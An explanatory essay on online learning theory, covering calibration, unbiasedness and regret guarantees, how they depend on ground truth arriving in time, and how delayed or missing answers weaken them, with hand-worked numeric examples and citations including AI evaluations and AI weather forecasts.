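# Guarantees That Hold Only Where Ground Truth Can Be Checked in Time

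## Predictions, answers and the time it takes to check them

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictors working through a sequence of cases. For each case the predictor, which may be a person, a formula or a trained model, gives an answer or a probability. It may later learn the correct answer, called the ground truth, and adjust before the next case. Researchers have proved that some methods stay accurate, in a precise sense, on every possible sequence, including one that an opponent picks to make them fail. Most of these results assume that the ground truth arrives soon enough to correct the predictor.

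Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, describe the standard version of the game, which goes back to work by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1998. In each round, a forecaster states the probability that the next outcome will be 1 rather than 0, while an adversary simultaneously picks the outcome. Both players then see both numbers before the next round. Seeing the outcome is the forecaster's only source of correction. A check is timely if the predictor learns the ground truth of one prediction before it must make the next relevant one, so every check in this game is timely.

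### Four kinds of delay

The delay of a prediction is the number of rounds between making it and learning its ground truth. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives each case its own delay, which is infinite if nobody ever supplies the ground truth. Situations differ in how the delays change as the sequence goes on.

Some predictions can be checked quickly. A weather service finds out whether one day's rain forecast was right before it issues the next. In AI, the closest match is formal proof. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step if it is written in the programming language Lean, so a model's Lean proofs can be checked almost immediately. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45% of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers from October 2026 came with some Lean code. The post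 also recommends a few tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, so even this check takes some work.

Other answers come after a limited delay. A doctor who suspects an infection gets the laboratory result within days. When a bank's fraud-detection model flags a payment, the bank learns whether the flag was right some weeks later, when the dispute closes. By then the model has scored many more payments without that answer. But because the delay is limited, answers about earlier payments keep arriving steadily.

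The delay can also keep growing. An insurer that sells one-year policies, then ten-year policies, then lifetime policies always prices its newest product on the record of shorter ones. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study a learner that must predict the results of computations too large to run. It sees small computations finish, then medium ones, but must always predict one much larger than any it has seen. In one of their examples, the nth question is whether the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7, so the 12th question is already about the trillionth digit.

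Measurements of AI systems have a related practical problem. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by the time a human expert needs for them. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. By November it had longer tasks, but the title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A long task does not necessarily take long to check, and software can score METR's original tasks automatically. But METR has people attempt most of the tasks to find out how hard they are, which takes longer for longer tasks.

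Some answers never come, such as how a job would have gone for someone who turned it down. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict whether a patient will recover after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of the 2,497 patients, the answer can't be known. For instance, when doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody learns whether the patient would have woken. Experts supplied guesses for these patients instead. Two of the models ranked the patients with known answers about equally well, scoring 0.882 and 0.884 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. For the other patients, one model's probabilities differed from the experts' average guess by 0.41, and the other's by only 0.05.

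The comparison supports only the conclusion that ranking the resolved cases well barely constrains a model's probabilities on the other cases. It does not show that the second model was better, because that model was trained on experts' guesses, which are not ground truth. The two models were also not really equal on the resolved cases, where the mean squared error of their probabilities was 0.116 for the first and 0.407 for the second.

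### Slow, costly and unchosen checks

An answer can be late because the event hasn't happened yet or because the answer takes a long time to compute. No amount of money or thought will bring forward the result of an election ten years away. The answer to a long computation is already fixed, and anyone with enough computing time could have it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate this difference with a computer whose output an onlooker cannot predict. If the output depends on a coin toss the onlooker missed, only observation will help, but if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the onlooker can make progress just by thinking for longer.

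Checking may also require human attention. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system that can hand cases from a language model to human experts. Only the experts' answers show how far the model's stated confidence can be trusted. The experts have limited capacity and cases queue for them, so these answers are few and arrive late.

Some predictions go unchecked even though checking them would be fairly easy. A bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as the problem of selective labels, long known in medicine as verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, partly based on how ill they look, so accuracy measured on those patients may not hold for the rest.

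What can be done about an unchecked case depends on why it is unchecked. If the answer is slow to arrive, we can only wait. If checking is costly, we can pay to check a few cases. Cases that nobody chose to check are easier to deal with but riskier to ignore, since whoever chose may have left out exactly the cases where the predictor is weak. Choosing which cases to check at random avoids this.

Some questions have no agreed right answer, which is a different problem from having to wait for one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, credits gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It describes the method as harder to apply where success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm". A slow question has a ground truth that will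 eventually be known, but an ill-defined one may have none, in which case the measures of accuracy below can't be applied.

### Calibration, unbiasedness and regret

In each round t, the predictor states a probability pₜ that a claim is true. The ground truth xₜ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and T is the number of rounds.

Calibration compares stated probabilities with frequencies. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every value α,

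Σₜ (xₜ − pₜ) · 1{pₜ = α} = 0

where 1{pₜ = α} equals 1 in the rounds when the forecaster said α and 0 in all others. So among the claims that got 70%, exactly 70% came true. The usual measure of failure takes the size of this sum for each α and adds the sizes up:

calibration error = Σα | Σₜ (xₜ − pₜ) · 1{pₜ = α} |

In practice, calibration means that among predictions given probability p, a fraction of about p come true. Ji and Gu point out that the calibration error is fragile. Suppose half the outcomes over T rounds are 1 and the forecaster says 50% every time, which gives an error of zero. If each forecast shifts by its own tiny amount, so that no two are alike, every round becomes its own group and the error jumps to about T/2. Many theorems therefore use a smoothed version that pools neighbouring forecasts.

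Unbiasedness starts from a weighting, a list of numbers wₜ between 0 and 1 that set how much each prediction counts. The predictor is unbiased on that weighting if

Σₜ wₜ (pₜ − xₜ) / Σₜ wₜ → 0

as the rounds go on, so that the average probability and the average truth value come together. The theorems require the weights to add up to infinity, which keeps the test from running out of cases. A subsequence, such as every tenth prediction, is the special case in which each weight is 0 or 1. The weights may depend on the date, the topic or the stated probability. They must not depend on the ground truth itself, because then a critic could pick out just the claims that came true, and any forecaster short of complete certainty would look too low.

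Regret compares the predictor with rivals. Choose a loss L, for example the squared error (pₜ − xₜ)², and a comparison class F of other predictors. Then

regret = Σₜ L(xₜ, pₜ) − min Σₜ L(xₜ, fₜ)

where fₜ is a rival's prediction in round t and the minimum runs over the rivals in F. A good guarantee makes regret grow more slowly than T, so that the average per round shrinks to zero.

A forecaster can have low regret and still be biased. In *Calibration via Regression*, Foster and Kakade consider a forecaster who predicts the average of the outcomes so far, on a sequence whose first half is all 0s and second half all 1s. Over a long run, the forecaster's mean squared error is 0.25, the same as the best constant forecast's, so the regret per round is almost zero. But the forecasts average about 15%, while half the outcomes are 1.

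### Ten predictions worked by hand

Suppose an analyst answers ten yes-or-no questions, one a week. The odd-numbered questions are about the next few days, and the correct answer to each arrives before the next question. The even-numbered ones are about the world in five years. Suppose also that the five years have passed and all ten correct answers are known.

| Question | Horizon | p | x | p − x | (p − x)² |
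|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | days | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 5 years | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | days | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 5 years | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 5 | days | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 5 years | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 7 | days | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 5 years | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| 9 | days | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 5 years | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.04 |

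The analyst's predictions are not perfectly calibrated. Of the five claims given 80%, four came true, as expected, but of the five given 20%, two came true instead of one. The calibration error is 0 + 1 = 1, or 0.1 per prediction.

If the short-range questions have weight 1 and the long-range questions have weight 0, the differences in the fifth column add up to zero, and the analyst's record shows no bias. With weight 1 on all ten questions, the bias is −1.0/10 = −0.1, and with weight ½ on the long-range questions, it is −0.5/7.5, or about −0.07.

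The analyst's squared errors add up to 2.2. The best constant forecast is 60%, since six of the ten claims were true, and its squared errors add up to 2.4. The analyst's regret against constant forecasts is therefore −0.2, which means the analyst did better than all of them. But regret depends heavily on which forecasts are included in the comparison. If they include one that gives 80% on the short-range questions and 40% on the long-range ones, with a total error of 2.0, the analyst's regret becomes +0.2.

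Ten predictions are far too few to show that a forecaster's probabilities were wrong. If each long-range claim had a 20% chance of coming true, and the claims were independent, two or more of the five would still come true about 26% of the time. The theorems describe how such sums behave as the number of predictions grows.

### What a guarantee on a subsequence covers

A guarantee on a subsequence is a claim about one set of weights, or about a family of them. Foster and Kakade prove one for an algorithm that handles d chosen subsequences at once. If subsequence i contains Tᵢ of the T rounds, the total bias on it is at most

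2 √( (Tᵢ + 1)(d + 1) ln(T + 1) )

In a run of a million rounds with five subsequences, the average bias on a subsequence of 100,000 rounds cannot exceed about 0.058, whatever the outcomes are. This guarantee assumes that the algorithm has the ground truth of every earlier round before it makes each prediction. Other guarantees assume less. For example, logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical sentences, have a guarantee for subsequences where a fast enough program can work out the earlier answers before the next prediction in the subsequence.

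For five years, nobody knew the ground truths of the analyst's five long-range questions. There are 32 possible combinations of answers, and the bias on the short-range questions is exactly zero in all of them. If all five long-range claims turn out false, the analyst's regret against constant forecasts is −1.4. If all five turn out true, it is +3.1, and the calibration error rises to 4. A guarantee for the short-range subsequence would not have ruled out any of the 32 combinations.

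Averaging over the whole sequence helps little when the late cases are rare. Suppose one question in a hundred is long-range, and the analyst gives each of those a probability of 0 when the truth is 1. The bias over all questions changes by only 0.01.

It can still be reasonable to trust a forecaster with a good record. The long-range questions may resemble the short-range ones, or the same knowledge may serve for both. But this is a bridging assumption that needs separate support, because neither the record nor the theorem provides it. The question is what anyone may conclude about a case whose answer will not come in time, and how much of that conclusion depends on this assumption.

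## Calibration can be achieved without knowledge

Forecasting is easiest when every answer arrives before the next forecast. Even then, a good record does not prove that the forecaster understood the process behind the outcomes. This became clear through a dispute in the 1980s about what rational people should believe about their own forecasts.

### A Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considered a coherent Bayesian, someone who holds and updates beliefs according to the laws of probability. Each evening this forecaster states the probability of rain for the next day, knowing how all earlier forecasts turned out. A critic then decides whether to test that day, using only what is known the evening before, including the forecast. Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain of being unbiased over any infinite sequence of days picked this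 way. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, each day's error has an expected value of zero given everything known the evening before, and the average of such errors tends to zero.

The theorem concerns only the forecaster's opinion of the forecasts. Joseph Kadane pointed out in a comment printed with the paper that someone who is sure of rain on every odd day and of dry weather on every even day is also coherent. Dawid found the result troubling, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated. If 80% of temperatures come out above a forecaster's stated medians, the sensible response is to adjust the forecasts, but a coherent forecaster is already certain that they won't need adjusting. The only way to avoid this problem would be to hold beliefs that stayed calibrated on every possible sequence, and Dawid doubted that such beliefs existed.

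*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proves the claim in its title in a single page. Oakes made the chance of rain depend on the forecast. If the forecast x is 50% or less, the chance of rain is x + 50%, and if it is higher, the chance is 100% − x. No forecast then matches how often it rains. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days with a 70% forecast.

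Dawid published a counterexample in the same year. An adversary can defeat any deterministic forecaster by making it rain if and only if the forecast is below 50%, a strategy Foster and Hart (2021) give in a footnote to *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5. Errors at the same forecast value have the same sign and so don't cancel, which makes the calibration error after T days at least T/2. According to *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecasting method fails, even if the test only separates high forecasts from low ones.

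### Randomizing defeats the adversary

The adversary's strategy works only if the adversary can predict the forecast. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), let the forecaster randomize, for example by announcing 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The adversary may know these odds and the entire past, but must choose the weather before the draw. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can then be calibrated in the long run on any sequence, without knowing what process produces it. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals repeatedly rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true".

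Hart's own proof, from 1995, starts by making the game finite. The game lasts T days, and the forecaster may announce only N evenly spaced values. With N = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster wants a low calibration error per day, and the adversary wants a high one.

Now suppose the adversary has to reveal their strategy in advance, including any randomization. The forecaster can work out the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the error per day. The frequency of rain will also differ from its chance through luck, which adds at most ½√(N/T) on average. Once T reaches N³, this second term is at most 1/(2N), so the expected total error is at most 1/N.

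The last step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers finite games whose players may randomize. If a player who knows the opponent's strategy in advance can always secure a given result, the player also has a single randomized strategy that secures it against every opposing strategy. So the forecaster can use one strategy to keep the expected error to at most 1/N without knowing anything about the adversary. With ten forecast values and 1,000 days, the expected error is at most 0.1, and with a hundred values and a million days, it is at most 0.01.

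This proof shows that a strategy exists without constructing it. Foster and Hart give a simple method, called forecast-hedging, in which today's error tends to offset past ones. For each forecast value, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more rainy days there were than the forecasts implied. Suppose the tally is +3 for 40% and −2 for 50%. The forecaster announces 40% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6, which balances the two tallies because 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2. The sum of the squared tallies, now 13, will rise by 0.53 on average if it rains and by 0.45 if it doesn't. If the forecaster had announced 40% without randomizing, rain would have raised the sum by almost 4.

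Using only the tallies, the forecaster has made the weather nearly irrelevant to the record. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because the method repairs the past record and makes no real prediction about tomorrow. But the tallies must be up to date, so the forecaster needs to know each day's weather before making the next forecast.

Nobody yet knows how fast the best possible forecaster can reduce calibration error. Hart's proof gives a total error of order T^(2/3) over T days, the same rate that Foster and Vohra reached. In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), Dagan, Golowich and colleagues lowered the exponent by a small unspecified amount and proved that an adversary can force an error of order T^0.54389. The best explicit upper bound is of order T^0.662942288, from Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*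 (2026). Leaving out constant factors, which could matter a lot, the lower and upper bounds are about 1,800 and 9,500 over a million days, or 0.0018 and 0.0095 per day.

### Passing many tests at once

Suppose it rains on even days and never on odd days. A forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration error of zero after any even number of days. But on even days alone, the forecast is 50% and it always rains, so the bias is −0.5. Testing odd and even days separately catches this forecaster, but would not catch the same forecaster if the pattern were slightly longer. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) consider two dry days followed by two wet days, repeated forever. A constant 50% forecast is then unbiased on both odd and even days, but it is biased on days that follow two dry days, because those are always wet.

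A checking rule uses what has happened so far to decide whether the next day counts towards a test. In *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra (2003) construct a forecasting scheme that passes the tests set by any countable collection of such rules, on every sequence. The collection can include every rule that a computer program could apply, and the forecaster still needs no prior knowledge of the process. For a few chosen subsequences, such as the even days, Foster and Kakade's bound also limits how large the bias can be after a given number of days.

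Another line of work removed the need to randomize by making the test less strict. Suppose a forecaster facing the one-line adversary alternates between 49.9% and 50.1%. It rains after every 49.9% and never after 50.1%, so both forecasts are badly miscalibrated when scored separately. When they are pooled, the average forecast is 50% and it rains on half the days. Kakade and Foster's smoothed test, also called weak calibration, pools nearby forecasts by weighting each error by a continuous function of the forecast. They showed in 2004 that a deterministic forecaster can pass this test on every sequence. Foster and Hart point out that such a forecaster stays calibrated even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

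Ji and Gu proved that an adversary can force a smoothed calibration error of order √T over T days. Forecasters can achieve this rate, so it is the best possible. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic algorithm whose forecasts always lie within a total distance of 2√T + 1 from some perfectly calibrated sequence. Over a million days, that is an average change of at most about 0.002 per forecast.

Multicalibration extends the test to groups of cases, such as patients of different ages. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, define it for a forecaster who sees some features cₜ of each case before forecasting and learns the answer straight afterwards. For every function h in a chosen class, the expected value of

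Σₜ h(cₜ, pₜ)(xₜ − pₜ)

must grow more slowly than T. The function h can pick out a group, a range of forecasts or a combination of the two. Farina and Perdomo turn any online learner with low regret over these functions into a multicalibrated forecaster, and they extend the method to delayed answers.

Group tests are harder to pass than the overall test. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that an adversary can force an error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds with only three non-overlapping groups, if group membership can depend on the forecast as well as the case. The best forecasters can keep their error on the overall test lower than that. But the error per round on the group tests still tends to zero, so a forecaster without knowledge can pass them too.

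### What a good record proves

Calibration is useful as long as the forecaster keeps seeing the outcomes. In Foster and Hart's example, a traveller in any city with a calibrated forecaster can decide to carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70%, without knowing how the forecaster works. They also suggest that we should be less surprised when well-known forecasters turn out to be calibrated. By June 2019, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given 107,962 events a 10% chance, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart claim only that calibration is easy enough to need no special explanation, not that such forecasters consciously balance their errors.

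A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can even have the worse record. If the outcomes are a million fair coin tosses, someone who says 50% every time will have a smoothed calibration error of about 400 on average. Ji and Gu cite a proof that a forecaster can do much better by adjusting the forecasts slightly to offset past errors, which makes the error grow only like a power of log T, where T is the number of tosses. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* describes the same weakness in the ordinary calibration error and warns that it gives forecasters an incentive to make deliberately biased predictions.

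All these guarantees depend on the forecaster correcting itself after each answer. Even Dawid's theorem, which covers only what forecasters must believe about themselves, depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without feedback, a coherent forecaster who regards events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated only if the events also seem independent. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both equally likely. Someone who never sees the results should say 50% for every toss, while being sure that the share of heads will not be close to 50%. If they saw each result, their forecasts would soon move towards 90% or 10%.

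Better tests only partly solve the problem of detecting ignorance. The countable collections of checking rules already rule out forecasters who miss any pattern a computer could check for. But Foster and Vohra's survey explains that passing countably many rules means only that the forecasts will match past outcomes when someone looks back from some distant date. Matching future outcomes would require passing every possible rule, and there are uncountably many.

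Nobody can finish such a test, but the survey also reports a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities always has at least a 95% chance of passing, then a randomizing forecaster with no knowledge can also pass with at least 95% probability, on every sequence of outcomes. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

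Scoring rules that reward sharp predictions can avoid this theorem. On the alternating days, the constant 50% forecast has a mean squared error of 0.25, while a forecaster who says 0% and 100% on the right days has an error of zero. No method can guarantee a score below 0.25 on every sequence, since nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on fair coin tosses. For the same reason, a test that required such a score would fail an expert whose subject really was random, so Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover it. The score also has to be compared with that of a simple alternative, because where it rains on 2% of days, a constant forecast of 2% scores about 0.02 without any skill.

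A forecaster can also get its sharpness from another forecaster. Hart mentions a method called calibeating, which is guaranteed to beat another forecaster's mean squared error by the amount of that forecaster's miscalibration. If an expert says 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one, the expert's mean squared error is 0.01, all of it due to miscalibration. A calibeater can learn to replace these forecasts with 100% and 0%, using only the expert's forecasts and whether it rained each day.

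A sharp and calibrated record is therefore good evidence that the forecasts tracked some real regularity, whether the forecaster discovered it or took it from another source, but it does not show how the forecaster would do without answers. Suppose each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 95%. One forecaster only knows to give a 95% chance of rain when the last known day was wet and 5% when it was dry. Another knows that the weather has a 5% chance of changing each day. While the answers arrive daily, their forecasts are identical, with a mean squared error of about 0.05, so no test of the record can distinguish them. If the rain gauge breaks after a wet day, then 30 days later the first forecaster still says 95%, while the second says 52%, which is correct.

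## Answers that arrive after a limited delay

Suppose the rain gauge still works, but each reading reaches the forecaster 99 days late. The forecaster must then make 99 more predictions before learning whether today's was right. Every forecast can eventually be checked, so the guarantees of online learning still hold, although they take much longer to become useful.

### Learners that take turns

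Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, studied forecasters who see the outcomes late. For a fixed delay D, they replace the learner with D + 1 independent copies that take turns. With D = 99, the first copy predicts in rounds 1, 101, 201 and so on, the second in rounds 2, 102, 202 and so on, up to the hundredth copy. The answer for round 1 arrives just before round 101, so each copy works on an independent subsequence, meaning one in which each answer is known before the next prediction.

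Suppose the original learner's regret over n promptly checked rounds is at most √n, leaving out constant factors. Each copy predicts in T/(D + 1) rounds, so its regret is at most √(T/(D + 1)). The total regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets, because one rival for the whole sequence cannot do better than the best rival for each copy. So

regret ≤ (D + 1) · √(T/(D + 1)) = √((D + 1)T)

For 10,000 rounds, this gives the following bounds:

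| Delay D | Copies | Rounds per copy | Total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 4,999 | 5,000 | 2 | 7,071 | 0.71 |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

If losses lie between 0 and 1, any predictor has regret of at most 1 per round, so the guarantee in the last row is trivial. With a delay of 99, it takes a million rounds to bring the bound back down to 0.01. In general, a delay of D multiplies the number of rounds needed by D + 1.

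Weinberger and Ordentlich proved that, with finitely many possible actions and observations, a strategy that takes turns in this way has the lowest worst-case regret. The method still looks wasteful, since each of the hundred copies ignores 99% of the answers. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and Zhang, 2025) describes it as requiring a lot of computation and performing poorly in practice.

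A simple example shows why delay must increase regret so much. Suppose the loss is the distance |p − x| between forecast and outcome, and an adversary tosses a fair coin once every 100 rounds and uses the result for the whole block. With a delay of 99, the learner sees none of a block's answers until the block is over, so its expected loss is 0.5 per round whatever it predicts. Over 100 blocks, the numbers of heads and tails usually differ. The better of "always 0" and "always 1" is wrong in about 46 blocks on average, so the learner's regret is about 400. If the adversary tossed a new coin every round, the regret over the same 10,000 rounds would be about 40.

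Delay does less harm when chance, rather than an adversary, produces the outcomes. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones. If the probability of rain never changes, a forecaster whose readings arrive 99 days late knows what a forecaster with prompt readings knew 99 days ago. In the example above, the regret would be roughly 100 + 99 instead of 1,000.

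The choice of loss matters too. Qiu and colleagues give a method for strongly convex losses, such as squared error, whose regret grows like the largest number of missing answers times ln T. With 99 answers missing, this comes to about 920 over 10,000 rounds, which is hardly an improvement on the general bound. Over a million rounds it comes to about 1,400, compared with 10,000 from the general bound.

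### Delays of different lengths

In practice, some answers take longer than others. Joulani and colleagues extended the turn-taking method to this case by keeping a pool of copies. Each new round goes to a copy that isn't waiting for an answer, and if all of them are waiting, a new copy joins the pool. The number of copies depends on how many answers are outstanding at once.

Quanrud and Khashabi (2015) showed in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* that a single ordinary learner can also cope with uneven delays. They studied online gradient descent, among other methods. It responds to each answer by moving its prediction a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If an answer is late, the method makes the correction when the answer arrives. The correction is then slightly out of date because other corrections have moved the prediction in the meantime.

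Quanrud and Khashabi bound the damage by counting these other corrections. If the predictions lie between 0 and 1 and the loss has a slope of at most 1, each correction moves the prediction by at most the step size η. Let S be the sum of dₜ + 1 over all rounds, where dₜ is the delay in round t. Their proof shows that

regret ≤ 1/(2η) + η(T/2 + 2S)

The first term comes from starting in the wrong place, which small steps take longer to correct. The second grows with the step size and the delays. The best choice of η gives regret of order √S. With a delay of 99 over 10,000 rounds, S is one million, and the bound including its constants is about 2,000, or 0.2 per round.

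This is a big improvement when only a few answers are very late. If one question in a hundred takes 5,000 rounds to resolve and the rest resolve immediately, a bound based on the longest delay gives a regret of about 0.71 per round over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. S is at most 510,000, so the bound based on the total is only about 0.07. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays*, mention a more extreme case: if the first answer is lost, the longest delay is T − 1, although the learner is never missing more than one answer.

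The total delay also equals the number of pending cases summed over all rounds. So the regret per round tends to zero as long as the average number of pending cases grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

### Calibration with late answers

Taking turns preserves calibration as well as low regret. In Hart's game with ten forecast values, 1,000 days were enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 0.1 per day. If the weather reports are 99 days late, a hundred copies of the forecaster each need 1,000 days to reach that error, or about 274 years in total. Combining the copies' records can't increase the error per day, because their errors at the same forecast value either add up or partly cancel.

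Farina and Perdomo's reduction from online learning to multicalibration avoids splitting the data. They consider a doctor who estimates each patient's chance of having a disease and learns the answer at a follow-up visit, which comes sooner for some patients than for others. The doctor wants forecasts that are unbiased on every test function h in some class, even though many other patients will arrive before the first one returns.

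Their forecaster combines an online learner with a solver. In each round, the learner chooses a test function hₜ, based on the errors it has seen. The solver then chooses a forecast, randomizing if necessary, so that the expected value of hₜ(cₜ, pₜ)(xₜ − pₜ) is at most a tiny number εₜ whatever the outcome. So the forecasts do well on the tests that the learner chose. If the learner also has low regret, no fixed test h would have exposed much more error than the chosen ones, which gives

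error on h ≤ regret + Σₜ εₜ

The solver needs only hₜ and the patient's features, not past outcomes. Late answers therefore affect only the learner, which can be replaced with any learner that tolerates delay. Farina and Perdomo use Quanrud and Khashabi's version of gradient descent, which gives a multicalibration error of order √S for a class of tests that are linear in fixed features. The error per round tends to zero if the total delay S grows more slowly than T². If the doctor got no results until the last day, the total delay would be about T²/2, and the guarantee would fail.

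### Prediction sets that adjust themselves

Some systems give a set of possible answers instead of a probability, such as a temperature range for tomorrow. Online conformal prediction adjusts the size of these sets so that they leave out the true answer at a chosen rate α, such as 10% of the time. It can also control other losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that software fails to mark in a medical image.

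Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, describe the method with delays. A model gives each possible answer a score between 0 and B, with higher scores for answers that fit its prediction less well. The set contains every answer that scores no more than a threshold rₜ. At the end of each round, the method updates the threshold using the losses Lₛ that have just come in:

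rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + η Σ (Lₛ − α)

With a target of 10%, each miss raises the threshold by 0.9η and each hit lowers it by 0.1η, so nine hits balance one miss. Wang and Simeone show that if no delay exceeds d_max and the system can keep track of every pending case, the gap between the average loss over T rounds and the target is at most

B/(ηT) + (d_max + 1)/T

To see why, imagine a second threshold that is updated with every loss immediately. It differs from the real one only because of the pending cases, and the difference is at most η · d_max. If the second threshold rises more than η · d_max above B, the real threshold is also above B. The set then contains every possible answer, so the loss is zero and the second threshold falls again. By a similar argument, it cannot fall far below zero. Its net change is therefore at most B + η(d_max + 1). This change equals η times the sum of Lₜ − α over all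 rounds, so dividing by ηT gives the bound.

With B = 1, η = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the gap is at most 1.2 percentage points if d_max is 100. If d_max is 5,000, the bound is 50 points, so a system that aims to miss 10% of the time might miss 60%. This average includes the pending cases, whose answers nobody has seen.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a related update that splits into interleaved sequences, like Weinberger and Ordentlich's copies. If each outcome arrives five steps later, the setting at step 6 depends on the result at step 1 and ignores steps 2 to 5. The paper's bound is much weaker for long delays, because each sequence has to correct its own starting error. With 100 sequences, a step size of 0.05, a target of 10% and 10,000 rounds, the bound allows a gap of 19 points.

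Weather forecasting suits this method because every forecast can be checked on a known date. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three AI weather models' forecasts of temperature and precipitation between 2022 and 2024. The models' 90% ranges usually contained the true value less than 90% of the time. For forecasts five days ahead, the researchers widened or narrowed each new range using results from forecasts at least five days old. Coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in days and within 0.1 points after about a month.

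This is far better than the theorem guarantees. With the study's step size of 0.01 and a scale of width 1, a bound of this kind would allow a gap of roughly 10 points after three years of daily forecasts. Real weather is less adversarial than the worst sequences the theorem covers.

Asch and colleagues also looked at days when the actual value was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. The original forecasts did worse on these days than overall. The correction helped with extreme temperatures but made only a marginal difference for extreme precipitation. The theorem doesn't cover these days separately, and the method can't treat them as a group in advance because they can be identified only after the outcome is known.

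### The cases still waiting

After 10,000 rounds with a delay of 99, there are 99 pending predictions. If all of them are wrong, they add just under 1 percentage point to the overall error rate. As the number of rounds grows, their share of the total shrinks toward zero, so a guarantee for the average can include them. But because they affect the average so little, the guarantee hardly limits the error rate among them, and a forecaster that got the first 9,901 predictions right could get all 99 pending ones wrong.

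Such a failure can't happen all the time if every case has the same delay, because each pending case eventually joins the record. A long good record therefore means that most past batches of pending cases turned out well, but it doesn't show that the current batch will. El Halabi and Brandt point out that even a severe run of misses after a sudden change may barely affect the long-run average, so they also measure the worst stretch of 100 or 250 steps.

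How much old answers reveal about pending cases depends on how quickly the process changes. In one of El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the correlation between forecast errors shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is 0.99, errors 40 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.67, but if it is 0.95, the correlation is only 0.13. In these simulations, the length of the delay relative to how long the correlation lasts was a good guide to the quality of the prediction ranges, but a weaker one when the size of the errors varied over time or the process switched between states. Judging pending cases from past answers therefore requires a bridging assumption about the process, even when every answer is certain to arrive.

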